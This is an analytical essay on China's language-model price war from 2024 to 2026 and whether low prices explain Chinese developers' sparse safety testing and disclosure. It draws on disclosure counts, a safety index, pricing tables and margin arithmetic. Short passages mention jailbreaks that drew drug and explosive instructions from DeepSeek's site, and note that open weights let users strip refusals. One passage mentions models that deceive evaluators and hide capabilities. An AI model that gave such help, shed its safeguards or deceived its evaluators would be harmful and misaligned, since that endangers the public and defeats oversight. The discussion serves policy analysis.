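# The Chinese language-model price war and safety investment

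## Prices, safeguards and the two explanations

In May 2024 Chinese developers of large language models, the software behind chatbots, began cutting their prices, some by more than 90 percent, and competition on price and speed of release has continued into 2026. Over the same period outside reviewers found that these companies publish few safety tests and that several of their models refuse few harmful requests. One explanation is that companies earning almost nothing on each sale have little money or time to spend on safety. Another is that they do not know how to do better. If Chinese developers lack technical knowledge, foreign laboratories could help by sharing their methods. If they have the knowledge but gain too little from using it, sharing more would change very little, and a regulator or a large customer would have to give them a reason to use it.

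### How a developer earns money from a model

Developers measure use in tokens, which are words or parts of words that a model reads or writes. Other companies connect their software to the model through a paid connection called an API. The developer bills them per million tokens, usually charging a higher rate for the text the model writes than for the text they send. Each use costs very little. At a flat price of $1 per million tokens, a customer-service conversation that uses 2,000 tokens costs a shop a fifth of a cent.

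Many developers also run a free chatbot at their own cost, hoping to earn from subscriptions, advertising or the size of the audience. Many Chinese developers also publish open weights, meaning that they release the model's trained parameters. Users can then download and customise the model instead of paying for access to a closed one, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. Other firms can also host the model and sell access for less than its developer charges. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, an episode from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, links the practice of publishing open weights to the industry's small income, with China's six leading AI companies together earning about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

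Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, before the company pays for research and staff. A developer that charges $1 per million tokens and spends 70 cents of that on chips and electricity has a gross margin of 30 percent. If it halves the price and its costs don't change, it loses 20 cents on every 50 cents of sales, a margin of minus 40 percent. But costs rarely stay the same, because engineers keep finding ways to serve a model with less computing, so a steep price cut doesn't by itself show that a company's margin is thin. A company with a thin or negative margin can also still pay for safety work if investors or a parent company fund it.

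### Which safeguards an outsider can see

"Safeguards" covers several kinds of work, and outsiders can check some of them far more easily than others.

Refusal training is the most visible safeguard. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, such as help making a weapon, and anyone with access can send such requests and count the refusals. Testers also try jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

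Filters on the hosted service are harder to judge because a tester on the company's website sees only the combined effect of model and filter. Separate software screens what users send and what the model returns, and staff may close the accounts of people who misuse it. DeepSeek, the start-up that set off the price war, published a jailbreak rate up to three times those of comparable models and offered a "risk control system" as the remedy, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*. Researchers at the China Media Project then tried DeepSeek's own website, where that system was presumably running, and still obtained instructions for making drugs and explosives in about five minutes. OpenAI closed their accounts after a single such prompt. The trial was informal, with only a few testers and no count of attempts, but it shows why a company's description of its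 filter is weak evidence of how well the filter works.

Both layers are much weaker when a model's weights are open. The filter runs on the developer's servers, so it isn't included when somebody downloads the model, and users can strip out the refusals. *The problem with DeepSeek*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, calls such guardrails trivial to remove. The remaining safeguard is testing before release. Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or escape human control. Transformer argues that such tests matter most for open models, since a developer that discovers a danger after publishing the weights cannot take them back. Outsiders also see less of this testing than of the other safeguards. They can rerun a refusal test for a few dollars, but they learn of a company's own pre-release tests only if the company publishes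 them.

### Two measurements of the gap

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, released the broadest count of published safety tests. It covered 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Four of the companies are large technology groups (Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance) and five are younger firms (DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu). The researchers found a published safety result that they could match to the specific model for 31 releases, or 3.6 percent, The Indian Express reported. Only nine releases, or 1.1 percent, had such a result at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

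Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes how the researchers collected 741 product models and 116 research models, then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive finding on harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the company had trained the model safely did not count, and a result for a flagship model did not carry over to its smaller or later versions. This second rule lowers the percentage, because a company that tests its main model thoroughly and then releases it in ten sizes scores one out of ten. SemiAnalysis itself warned readers against ranking the companies by their percentages, because the companies name and divide their versions differently. So 3.6 percent is a poor estimate of the share of *important* Chinese models that came with a safety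 result.

The figure of nine is harder to explain away. Antipov (2026, *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*) adds that only four of the nine publications covered the model's behaviour, that only three covered cyber or biological capabilities, and that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of those capabilities. Results for another 16 models appeared after release, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. A late result can mean that testing was late, or only that the technical report came out weeks after the model. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, 93 percent of releases had no published result. According to SemiAnalysis, no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

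A breakdown by year would help test whether falling prices reduced safety work. If the share of releases with a published result fell after May 2024, that would support this explanation, while a flat share would count against it. The figures in the press cannot show such a change because they are totals for the whole period. Yearly figures would still need careful interpretation, since few developers anywhere published jailbreak results in 2021, and the release of many small variants could lower the share even if testing stayed the same.

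The Summer 2026 *AI Safety Index* has a wider scope. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng, who heads a safety institute in Beijing, then graded the companies against absolute standards. Each expert graded only the domains they were competent to judge and decided how to weigh the indicators. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, and then averaged the domains, on the American scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. It also sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered; Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral did not.

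| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
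| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The columns are more informative than the totals. "Risk assessment" covers dangerous-capability tests and outside testing before release, and all three Chinese companies failed it. "Current harms" rests largely on how models perform on public safety benchmarks, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud earned a C- there, a little below OpenAI and well above Meta. It also covers watermarking, privacy and military use, so it doesn't measure refusals alone. Two of the three Chinese developers look middling on how their models behave but very weak on what they test for and publish, which is hard to explain if they lack skill across the board.

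Between the Winter 2025 edition and this one, Z.ai fell from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F, while Alibaba Cloud stayed at D-. Blaming Chinese prices for the decline would be rash, because OpenAI and xAI also fell and the institute had added two indicators and a new panel member.

Neither measurement covers tests that companies run but do not publish. Baptista's Reuters report, *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, stresses that SemiAnalysis assessed disclosure, not whether the companies had tested their models internally. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and cannot verify companies' claims. Companies certainly do some testing out of public view. DeepSeek states in a public document, which Arab48 summarises, that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks. In July 2025 the China Academy of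 Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated institute, published ratings of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and placed nine of them at medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, but it anonymised most of the results it reports. Developers must also file public-facing models with regulators before launch, although Qian's *China's AI Landscape* found that a filing covers a whole model family and that later versions mostly do not appear in the registry.

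Sometimes information goes to the state instead of the public. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* recounts that Z.ai kept a public ledger of software vulnerabilities GLM-5.3 had found, then took it down and announced that future findings would go through state databases. Silence from a Chinese company is therefore a less reliable sign of neglect than silence from an American one.

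SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American developers, which makes its count hard to judge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some major launches, but that doesn't show what share of their models the reports cover. Under the same rules, which include every small variant in the total, an American company with a large catalogue might score low too. The index does compare developers across countries, but it includes only three Chinese developers and leaves out ByteDance, Moonshot and MiniMax.

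### What each explanation predicts

According to the know-how explanation, safeguards are thin because developers do not know how to build better ones. If this is right, companies that make a serious attempt should still get poor results, rich companies should do about as badly as poor ones, and the gap should close as methods spread, even if prices and laws do not change.

The simplest version of this explanation already looks doubtful. *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, cites a database by the consultancy Concordia AI in which Chinese safety papers rise from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the second edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a document from the country's most influential AI standards body, as a comprehensive account of how Chinese experts understand the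 risks and their remedies. The third edition, of September 2026, warns of models that deceive their evaluators and hide what they can do. But university research does not give start-ups experienced testers. Testing well for dangerous capabilities takes practical skill, especially in drawing out a model's best performance, and that skill could be scarce inside companies even though the country as a whole has plenty of theory.

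According to the incentive explanation, developers could build better safeguards but gain too little from doing so. The price-war explanation is one version of this, in which low prices, thin margins and hurried releases are the cause. CSET, a Georgetown University centre, translated the Chinese safety standard for generative AI as *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*. In its introductory note, it doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, given the industry's "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration". NDTV Profit, citing Nikkei Asia, counts 16 Chinese model releases in a single month of 2026. If price is the cause, safeguards should have weakened after May 2024, companies with comfortable margins or rich parent companies should have better safeguards than the rest, and a company that raises its prices should improve its safeguards. The F grades of xAI and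 Mistral, neither of which depends on the Chinese market, suggest that a developer can have poor safeguards without a Chinese price war.

Three other incentive explanations do not involve prices. One is the absence of legal penalties. SemiAnalysis notes that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to test a model simply because it is powerful. If this explanation is right, companies should do what the law requires and little more, whatever their profit margins. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reports something close to this, commending Chinese companies for practices that domestic regulation requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents.

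Another possibility is that customers do not ask for safety. If customer demand determines safeguards, services sold to banks or hospitals should have more of them than weights that hobbyists download for free. Neither SemiAnalysis nor the Future of Life Institute surveyed buyers, so their figures cannot be used to test this.

Developers may also believe that their models are not yet dangerous. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies debate, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). The belief has some support, since Transformer thought DeepSeek's V3.2 model was probably too weak to be dangerous, even as it criticised the company for skipping tests. If this belief drives behaviour, dangerous-capability tests should appear first at the companies nearest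 the frontier and become more common as models improve, whatever the price level. The belief would be a weaker explanation for why a model answers ordinary harmful requests, which are a problem even with much less capable models. It also fits DeepSeek less well than it used to, since a recent paper co-authored by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy".

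These explanations can all be partly true, but two of them, lack of money and lack of know-how, are hard to tell apart. A start-up that cannot afford biosecurity specialists will lack know-how because it lacks money, and from outside its failure looks the same as one caused by ignorance alone. Telling them apart requires knowing what each company charged, who paid for its development, which safety methods it demonstrably had, and how its models behaved under test. The most informative cases are companies that had both the money and the methods.

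## The price cuts from May 2024 to 2026

The price war began on 6 May 2024, when DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2 and charged 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. Baidu was then charging 120 yuan per million tokens for ERNIE 4.0, according to KrASIA, a business news site. Within sixteen days, six other companies had responded with lower prices.

| Date in 2024 | Developer | Model | Price per million tokens | Place in the developer's range |
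|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V2 | 1 yuan input, 2 yuan output | Main model |
| 11 May | Zhipu | GLM-3-Turbo | 5 yuan cut to 1 | Older, lighter model |
| 15 May | ByteDance | Doubao Pro | 0.8 yuan input | Top model |
| 21 May | Alibaba | Qwen-Long | Input 20 yuan cut to 0.5 | Model for long documents |
| 21 May | Baidu | ERNIE Speed, ERNIE Lite | Free | Light models |
| 22 May | Tencent | Hunyuan-Lite | Free | Light model |
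| 22 May | Tencent | Hunyuan-Pro | Input price cut by 70 percent | Top model |
| 22 May | iFlytek | Spark Lite | Free | Light model |
| 22 May | iFlytek | Spark3.5 Max | 21 yuan | Top model |

Alibaba also cut Qwen-Long's output price by 90 percent, to 2 yuan, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI大模型火爆價格戰 阿里雲「通義千問」減價97%*. A shop whose thousand customer conversations used 1.5 million input tokens and half a million output tokens would have paid 40 yuan on 20 May and 1.75 yuan a day later. Baidu responded with its two free models four hours after Alibaba's cut.

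Zhang Junlin, who led research at the social network Sina Weibo, thought the companies had little choice but to cut prices. He told Zheng (2024), in *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War*, that their models had become so alike that a company that kept its price risked falling behind. At least one start-up, Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI, kept its price anyway, charging 20 yuan for its newest model, Yi-Large. Lee said that price wars hurt everyone who joins them.

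Buyers of the best models saved less than the announcements suggested. Baidu's ERNIE Speed and ERNIE Lite were lighter versions of the company's model, as *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024) pointed out, although Zheng's report calls them flagships. After the cuts, Baidu's ERNIE-4.0 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max still cost 120 yuan per million tokens, according to Taiwan's Commercial Times, which did not separate input from output. iFlytek correctly advertised Spark3.5 Max as costing less than a fifth of that, but its price was still 42 times what Alibaba now charged for input to Qwen-Long. Only DeepSeek and ByteDance offered their top models at about 1 yuan. In 2024 a company could therefore give away a small model and still charge a normal price for its large one, so a "97 percent cut" is a poor guide to how its income changed.

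### Why companies could charge so little

Engineering explains part of the price cuts. A "mixture of experts" model consists of many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's 2026 model V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters but uses about 13 billion, under 5 percent, for each token, according to 鉅亨網's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash正式API上線！ Agent能力暴漲6倍 價格僅Claude 1/90* (2026). The developer's computing costs are roughly proportional to the smaller number.

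Memory is the other large cost. While a model answers, the server stores intermediate results for all the text so far. In a long conversation these fill the chip's memory, so it can serve fewer customers at once. DeepSeek compresses these results, and reports that for text of a million tokens, its V4 models need about a tenth of the memory and 27 percent of the computation per token that V3.2 needed. Developers can also store and reuse the results for text that many requests share, such as a long set of instructions, which is why price lists have a separate, much lower rate for "cached" input. *Token价格分化，豆包加速商业化* (雷, 2026), in the 21st Century Business Herald, reports that Xiaomi, the phone and car maker, reached a 93 percent success rate in finding stored results to reuse.

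The large technology groups also had a commercial reason to cut prices. They treated the model as a "storefront", in KrASIA's word, for their cloud services. A company that builds its software on Alibaba's free or nearly free model will probably also rent Alibaba's servers, storage and databases. Fu Sheng, the head of the app developer Cheetah Mobile, told Zheng that start-ups had nothing comparable to sell and would need another way to earn money.

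Some companies also sold at a loss. According to 雷, developers funded low prices in 2024 from company cash and their parent groups' resources, while in 2026 most of the leading ones relied on cheaper serving. This division by date is useful but too neat. DeepSeek-V2 set off the first round, and KrASIA calculated that High-Flyer, the investment fund behind DeepSeek, could earn a gross margin above 70 percent on its servers at those prices. That figure was an upper limit, since it assumed servers running at peak use. Free models, by contrast, lose money because even a well-designed model costs something to serve, though the loss is small for a model as light as ERNIE Lite.

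DeepSeek's own prices in 2026 suggest that technology does not explain every cut. The company released a preview of V4-Pro, its most capable model, on 24 April and charged 12 yuan per million tokens of uncached input, according to the technology outlet Zhidongxi. Two days later it cut the price by 75 percent. The efficient design was already in place at the higher price, and the cost of serving the model is unlikely to have fallen by three quarters in two days, so the discount was a way to attract customers.

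Of these companies, only those that sell below cost and have no other income face the kind of pressure that the price-war explanation assumes.

### Later rounds, and the split of 2026

Over the following year, the price cuts spread to newer kinds of model. On the last day of 2024, Alibaba cut the price of Qwen-VL-Max, which reads images, by 85 percent. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 at 16 yuan per million output tokens, several times V2's price but a small fraction of what OpenAI charged for a comparable model. In February, DeepSeek ended an introductory offer on its general model, V3, and raised the output price from 2 yuan to 8. Baidu priced its own reasoning model, X1, at half of R1's rate in March and halved that price in April. In June, ByteDance released Doubao 1.6, which it said cost about a third as much to use as its predecessor. The input price for shorter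 requests was 0.8 yuan, the same as Doubao Pro's in May 2024, though output cost 8 yuan.

A lower price per token did not always lower the bill, because reasoning models use many more tokens per answer. Li Boxun, the chief technology officer of the computing firm Infinigence AI, estimated that a typical exchange grew from a few hundred Chinese characters in the early chatbots to about 10,000 tokens with reasoning models and more than 50,000 in 2026. His figures come from *The AI token takeover in China* (2026), a report by the Chinese magazine Caixin carried in The Business Times. Much of the latest growth comes from agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps and call the model at each one.

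That demand coincided with a shortage of chips, and some prices began to rise in March 2026. Tencent Cloud raised the prices of core models by more than 430 percent. Alibaba Cloud announced increases of 5 to 34 percent for some computing services, and Zhipu also raised its prices sharply. In June, ByteDance charged twice as much for Doubao 2.1 as for the previous version. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors that servers cost more than twice what they had in January 2025 and that model prices would keep rising for a year or two.

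Other prices fell sharply in the same months. On 22 May DeepSeek declared its 75 percent discount on V4-Pro permanent. Five days later Xiaomi cut the prices of its MiMo-V2.5 models by as much as 99 percent. According to 雷, the largest cut applied only to certain specifications, although Jiang (2026), in *AI for less*, describes the model as 99 percent cheaper. Xiaomi abolished its surcharge for long inputs at the same time, so the typical customer presumably saved less than 99 percent. By mid-June Tencent had cut the price of one of its models by nearly 70 percent, MiniMax had halved the price of its new M3, and Alibaba was selling Qwen3.7-Max at half price during a midyear shopping festival.

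A company's need for customers seems to have mattered as much to its prices as the quality of its model. Commentators usually say the price cuts split the market into cheap general-purpose models and expensive models for difficult work. Bank of America analysts, in a note summarised by the Russian technology site iXBT in September, thought that basic use was becoming a commodity and that only strong reasoning, long inputs, work with images and sound, or agent abilities could still command a premium. Moonshot's Kimi K3, at $15 per million output tokens, fits this description. But V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max were their developers' best models, and both were on sale at deep discounts in June.

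### DeepSeek's peak-hour prices

Accounts of DeepSeek's summer pricing contradict one another, mainly because the company announced one increase and carried out another.

On 29 June DeepSeek emailed developers that the finished version of V4 would appear in mid-July and that prices would then double during working hours, from 9 to 12 and from 14 to 18 Beijing time. Output from V4-Pro would cost 12 yuan instead of 6 during those hours, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek V4正式版7月中旬上線，高峰時段API價格將翻倍* (2026). DeepSeek missed the mid-July date. It released the finished version of the smaller model, V4-Flash, on 31 July, but not that of V4-Pro, as Caixin's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4-Flash Model as China’s AI Race Intensifies* (2026) noted. DeepSeek had still not given a starting date for peak pricing, 叶 (2026) confirmed the next day in *DeepSeek V4-Flash正式版来了！AI开发者实测*.

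Some outlets misreported the delay. Digital Trends reported that DeepSeek had abandoned the scheme and halved its prices, but DeepSeek was still announcing double rates at peak hours in the price list that 鉅亨網 reproduced on 31 July. iXBT wrongly reported that the scheme had been introduced in July.

DeepSeek then warned customers in early August of a general price increase, without giving figures, and published the new prices on 13 August. They took effect at midnight on 17 August, Beijing time, according to 中国证券报's *DeepSeek API服务，8月17日起调价* (2026). NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek Increases Prices For AI Services By Multiple Times* (2026) gives the date as 16 August, which it still was in Europe and America. From 23 August, DeepSeek charged the lower rate at all hours on weekends, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek再度宣布調價，周末統一按低谷時段價格計費* (2026).

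| V4-Pro, yuan per million tokens | Cached input | Uncached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch price, 24 April 2026 | 1 | 12 | 24 |
| Discount price, from 26 April | 0.025 | 3 | 6 |
| Planned peak price (never charged) | 0.05 | 6 | 12 |
| Peak price, from 17 August | 0.3 | 9 | 27 |
| Off-peak price, from 17 August | 0.15 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

(The launch price for output is worked back from the 75 percent discount.)

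In August, output at peak hours cost four and a half times the discounted price, and even customers who worked only at night paid more than double. Compared with the April launch prices, peak output cost about an eighth more, but off-peak output cost little more than half as much and every kind of input was cheaper. DeepSeek had mostly withdrawn a four-month promotion that it had called permanent in May.

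DeepSeek said the change was a way to allocate scarce computing. The two-tier structure fits that explanation, since a surcharge at busy hours gives customers a reason to move work that can wait, but the explanation does not show why the night rate also rose. According to a syndicated report in NDTV Profit, DeepSeek was raising a large sum from investors and preparing to go public, which would give it a reason to show better margins.

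### Whether the price war ended

The best evidence that prices rose in 2026 comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated institute that also rates models for safety. In a report of 23 October 2026, the academy put the average domestic price at 13.46 yuan for January to August, up from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025, according to IT之家's *报告称 2026 年国内大模型均价翻倍，每秒吞吐量也翻倍* (2026). The 2026 figure is sometimes wrongly described as covering only the first half of the year. It is a "normalised" price, adjusted for different ways of billing, as Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026) explains. The academy's monitoring platform follows more than a hundred models on over 30 Chinese and foreign services, according to 经济参考报's *全国首个Token服务性能监测平台发布* (2026).

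An average like this can double without any company raising a price. Suppose the market has two models, priced at 2 and 10 yuan, so the average is 6. If a developer launches a third at 30 yuan, the average rises to 14. Something like this probably accounts for part of the rise, since 聯合新聞網's *大陸AI大模型服務 揮別價格戰* (2026) attributes it to a surge in business demand for expensive flagships, whereas the earlier price war had been about light models. The same article denies that higher industry costs were to blame, which is hard to accept in full because Alibaba's chief executive was telling investors that the cost of servers had doubled.

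The academy also put the price of typical foreign models released in 2026 at 117.8 yuan, nearly nine times the Chinese average even after Chinese prices had doubled.

A second measure moved the other way. Silicon Data's index of worldwide spending on tokens fell from $2.05 per million in late May to 97 cents on 31 August, the lowest since the index began at the end of 2025. Analysts attributed the fall mainly to inexpensive Chinese models, according to 聯合新聞網's *中國大陸低成本服務引發削價競爭 AI詞元價格跌至歷史新低*, though price cuts at OpenAI contributed. The two measures can both be right, because the first averages what Chinese services charge over eight months, while the index covers the whole world. If the index follows spending, as its name suggests, it also falls whenever buyers switch to a cheaper model, even if no price changes. It reached its low two weeks after DeepSeek's increase.

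Opinion was also unsettled. In August, Rob Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence described Chinese providers as "trapped in a brutal price war, prioritizing market share over profitability" in the Los Angeles Times' *China’s AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a ‘death zone’*. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told the state-owned Global Times in June that he expected low prices to become the norm (*Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves*, 2026). In October he told the same newspaper that the industry had moved from "burning cash" to earning money through service. Both of Wang's remarks matched the news of the month in which he made them, which is a reason not to rely on either.

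The claim that the price war was over by the autumn of 2026 is therefore too strong. Companies had stopped racing to give models away because they no longer had spare computing capacity, and several had shown that customers would accept large price increases. But they were still competing hard on price for ordinary work, and a fall in chip costs could restart the race. The increases could eventually help test the price-war explanation, but SemiAnalysis stopped counting published tests only four weeks after DeepSeek's increase, too early to show any effect.

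### The defence of low prices, and Beijing's position

Many leaders of Chinese AI companies welcomed the price war, at least in public. At a conference in June 2024, Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu, compared very cheap models to water and electricity and said developers would have more room to grow once people could use the models without worrying about the cost. Wang Xiaochuan of the start-up Baichuan hoped cheap access would persuade many companies that were training their own models out of fear to become customers instead, which would reduce waste. *LLM price war sees cream rise to top* (Cheng, 2024), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reported both remarks. Two years later, Zhang announced price rises to investors.

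The economists 欧阳 and 黄 (2026) set out the argument more formally, as a loop, in *词元(Token)经济的内涵特征、基本规律与发展策略*. Lower costs allow lower prices, which increase use. More use spreads the fixed costs over more tokens, which lowers the cost per token again. Whether the loop is profitable depends on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. After a cut of 97 percent, a developer needs about 33 times as much use to keep the same revenue, and still more to cover the extra computing.

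Use did grow by far more than that. Liu Liehong, the head of China's National Data Administration, said that the country used about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and over 140 trillion in March 2026, according to 网易's *Token中文名定了* (2026). Lower prices explain only part of this roughly 1,400-fold increase, because the models also improved enormously and agents use many tokens for one job. Growth in use helps pay for safety work only when each additional token brings in more than it costs to serve, which is never the case with a free model.

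Chinese officials have meanwhile been campaigning against *neijuan*, or involution, which means competition that wears companies down without creating value. The Communist Party's Politburo warned against it in July 2024, and a revised law on unfair competition, in force since October 2025, forbids online platforms from making their merchants sell below cost. The campaign has mostly targeted carmakers, solar manufacturers and delivery platforms. A Digital Trends article about AI prices reports that officials have publicly warned technology companies too, but it does not identify the officials or the occasion. The article was also wrong about DeepSeek's plans, so it is weak evidence that Beijing has intervened in the language-model price war. The rule on merchants does not obviously apply either, because a developer that sells its own model cheaply is not forcing anyone else to do so.

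Governments have demonstrably made AI cheaper to buy. Shanghai's economic and information technology commission invited companies in the city to apply for vouchers towards renting computing power and "token vouchers" towards the cost of using other companies' models (上海市经济信息化委, 2026). These vouchers lower customers' bills without reducing developers' income, so they should ease the pressure on margins somewhat. They could also help weaker developers survive and keep undercutting the rest. Digital Trends similarly says that public support for computing and electricity allows companies to keep operating with little or no profit.

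## How low prices and fast releases can reduce safety work

A developer that cuts its price earns less from each token it sells, which affects some kinds of safety work more than others. Specialists and tests cost about the same however many tokens the company sells, while a filter adds a cost to every token. Testing before release also takes time, which a company in a hurry may value more than the money.

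### Staff and tests

In an example with invented figures, a developer sells a trillion tokens a day at 1 yuan per million, for revenue of 365 million yuan a year. At a gross margin of 20 percent, its gross profit is 73 million yuan, and a safety programme costing 40 million yuan a year would take 55 percent of that. If it sold the same volume at 10 yuan per million with a margin of 60 percent, its gross profit would be 2.19 billion yuan, and the same programme would take under 2 percent.

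| Share of gross profit that the programme takes | 20 percent margin | 60 percent margin |
|---|---|---|
| Price of 1 yuan per million tokens | 55 percent | 18 percent |
| Price of 10 yuan per million tokens | 5.5 percent | 1.8 percent |

The comparison overstates the advantage of the high price, because a company that charged ten times as much would sell fewer tokens. At 1 yuan per million tokens and a 20 percent margin, the developer keeps 0.2 yuan. At 10 yuan and a 60 percent margin, it keeps 6 yuan, so it would have to sell 30 times as many tokens at the low price to afford the same programme. Token use in China grew by far more than that between 2024 and 2026, so a company that kept its market share could have made this price cut and still had more to spend on testers.

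A programme on the American scale might cost more than 40 million yuan. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* guesses that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous capabilities, spend $5 million and $15 million a year. Allowing for higher salaries, it supposes that OpenAI would need $25 million to do the same work. It expected training GPT-6 to cost $25 billion or more, about a thousand times as much. But $25 million is about 180 million yuan, more than twice the invented developer's gross profit at the low price. The estimate is rough, and Chinese salaries might bring it down. Still, training a model cheaply doesn't make a biology test cheaper, so a thrifty company has to spend a larger share of its budget on the same tests.

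### Filters

Suppose a filter adds 0.05 yuan in computing costs per million tokens. That is a quarter of the 0.2 yuan the developer keeps at the low price, but less than 1 percent of the 6 yuan it keeps at the high price. Selling more tokens doesn't reduce the filter's share, because its cost grows with sales. The developer can save money by using a smaller filter, checking only part of the traffic, or leaving API customers to arrange their own filters.

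Chinese companies run some filters despite their low prices. The host of The Cognitive Revolution saw several Chinese apps start to answer a sensitive question and then replace the answer with a refusal, probably because of a filter. He couldn't always tell whether API customers got the same filter. Thin margins don't stop a company from filtering when it has another strong reason to do it.

### Time before release

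Testing need not delay a release, because a company can test early versions of a model while still training it. But the final version may behave differently, and if testers find a serious problem at the end, the company has to postpone the launch or go ahead anyway. If a rival will release a better model twelve weeks after the planned launch, a four-week delay for more testing takes away a third of the time the new model has to win customers.

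A developer loses less profit from this delay when its prices are low. Four weeks without any income would cost the invented developer about 6 million yuan of gross profit at the low price and about 170 million at the high one. If a company that earns almost nothing on its tokens still hurries, it must fear losing something other than immediate profit, such as customers who won't return or a place in the rankings before it next asks investors for money. Low prices and fast releases are therefore separate pressures, and a developer with high prices could feel just as much pressure to release quickly.

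### Open weights

A company that hosts another developer's open model hasn't paid for its training or testing, so it needs to recover only the cost of serving it. If the developer adds the cost of its safety work to its price, customers can move to the host. Customers who find the developer's filter annoying can also look for a host without one.

Financial pressure can also support safeguards. Interconnected (2026), a newsletter whose author visited eleven Chinese laboratories that spring, reports that companies were dividing over whether to publish their largest models. Some, depending on their finances, now saw little point in giving away models with a trillion or more parameters, which nobody can run on a local machine, and preferred to sell access through their own APIs. The companies most devoted to publishing such models belonged to conglomerates with other income. A company that withholds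 its weights keeps its filter in place, so a shortage of revenue may leave it with more control over misuse.

People whom The Cognitive Revolution's host met in China were less worried about publishing weights. They told him that models with trillions of parameters would mostly run inside other companies' services, where a government could regulate them. This is a fair point about individuals with laptops, but it is less reassuring about the companies that host the models, which also compete on price and may operate in countries that don't regulate them.

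### Investors' money

The main objection to the invented example is that start-ups pay for development with investors' money, not out of gross profit. MiniMax, for instance, had revenue of $79 million in 2025 and an adjusted net loss of $250 million, according to Fortune (2026). A company that can sustain a loss that large could probably also fund the example's safety programme, which would cost less than $6 million.

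I find no good answer to this as far as ability to pay is concerned.

Low prices may still affect what a company *chooses* to pay for. A start-up with little income has to return to its investors sooner, and they can judge user growth or a benchmark ranking far more easily than a careful biosecurity test. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, reports that text models and general assistants earn little inside China. It also describes a shrinking field, with more than 100 models at the exhibition in 2025 and far fewer a year later. A company worried about its next funding round may drop work that doesn't help secure it. But this claim is weaker than the one about margins, because investors with no interest in safety could have the same effect on a company with high prices.

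### What a seller has to lose

Price can also affect how much a company cares about its reputation. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked why sellers maintain a quality that buyers can't check before they pay. A seller could cut quality and keep the savings, but it has a reason not to if buyers will eventually notice and leave, and if their future purchases are worth more to it than the savings. If the price only just covers the cost, the seller loses nothing when customers leave. Klein and Leffler concluded that buyers have to pay a premium to give the seller a reason to maintain quality.

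The invented developer shows how much the premium can matter. It saves 40 million yuan a year by dropping its safety programme. Suppose that customers have some chance each year of finding out, and that they all leave if they do. Keeping the programme then pays if

G ≥ S × (1 + r/d),

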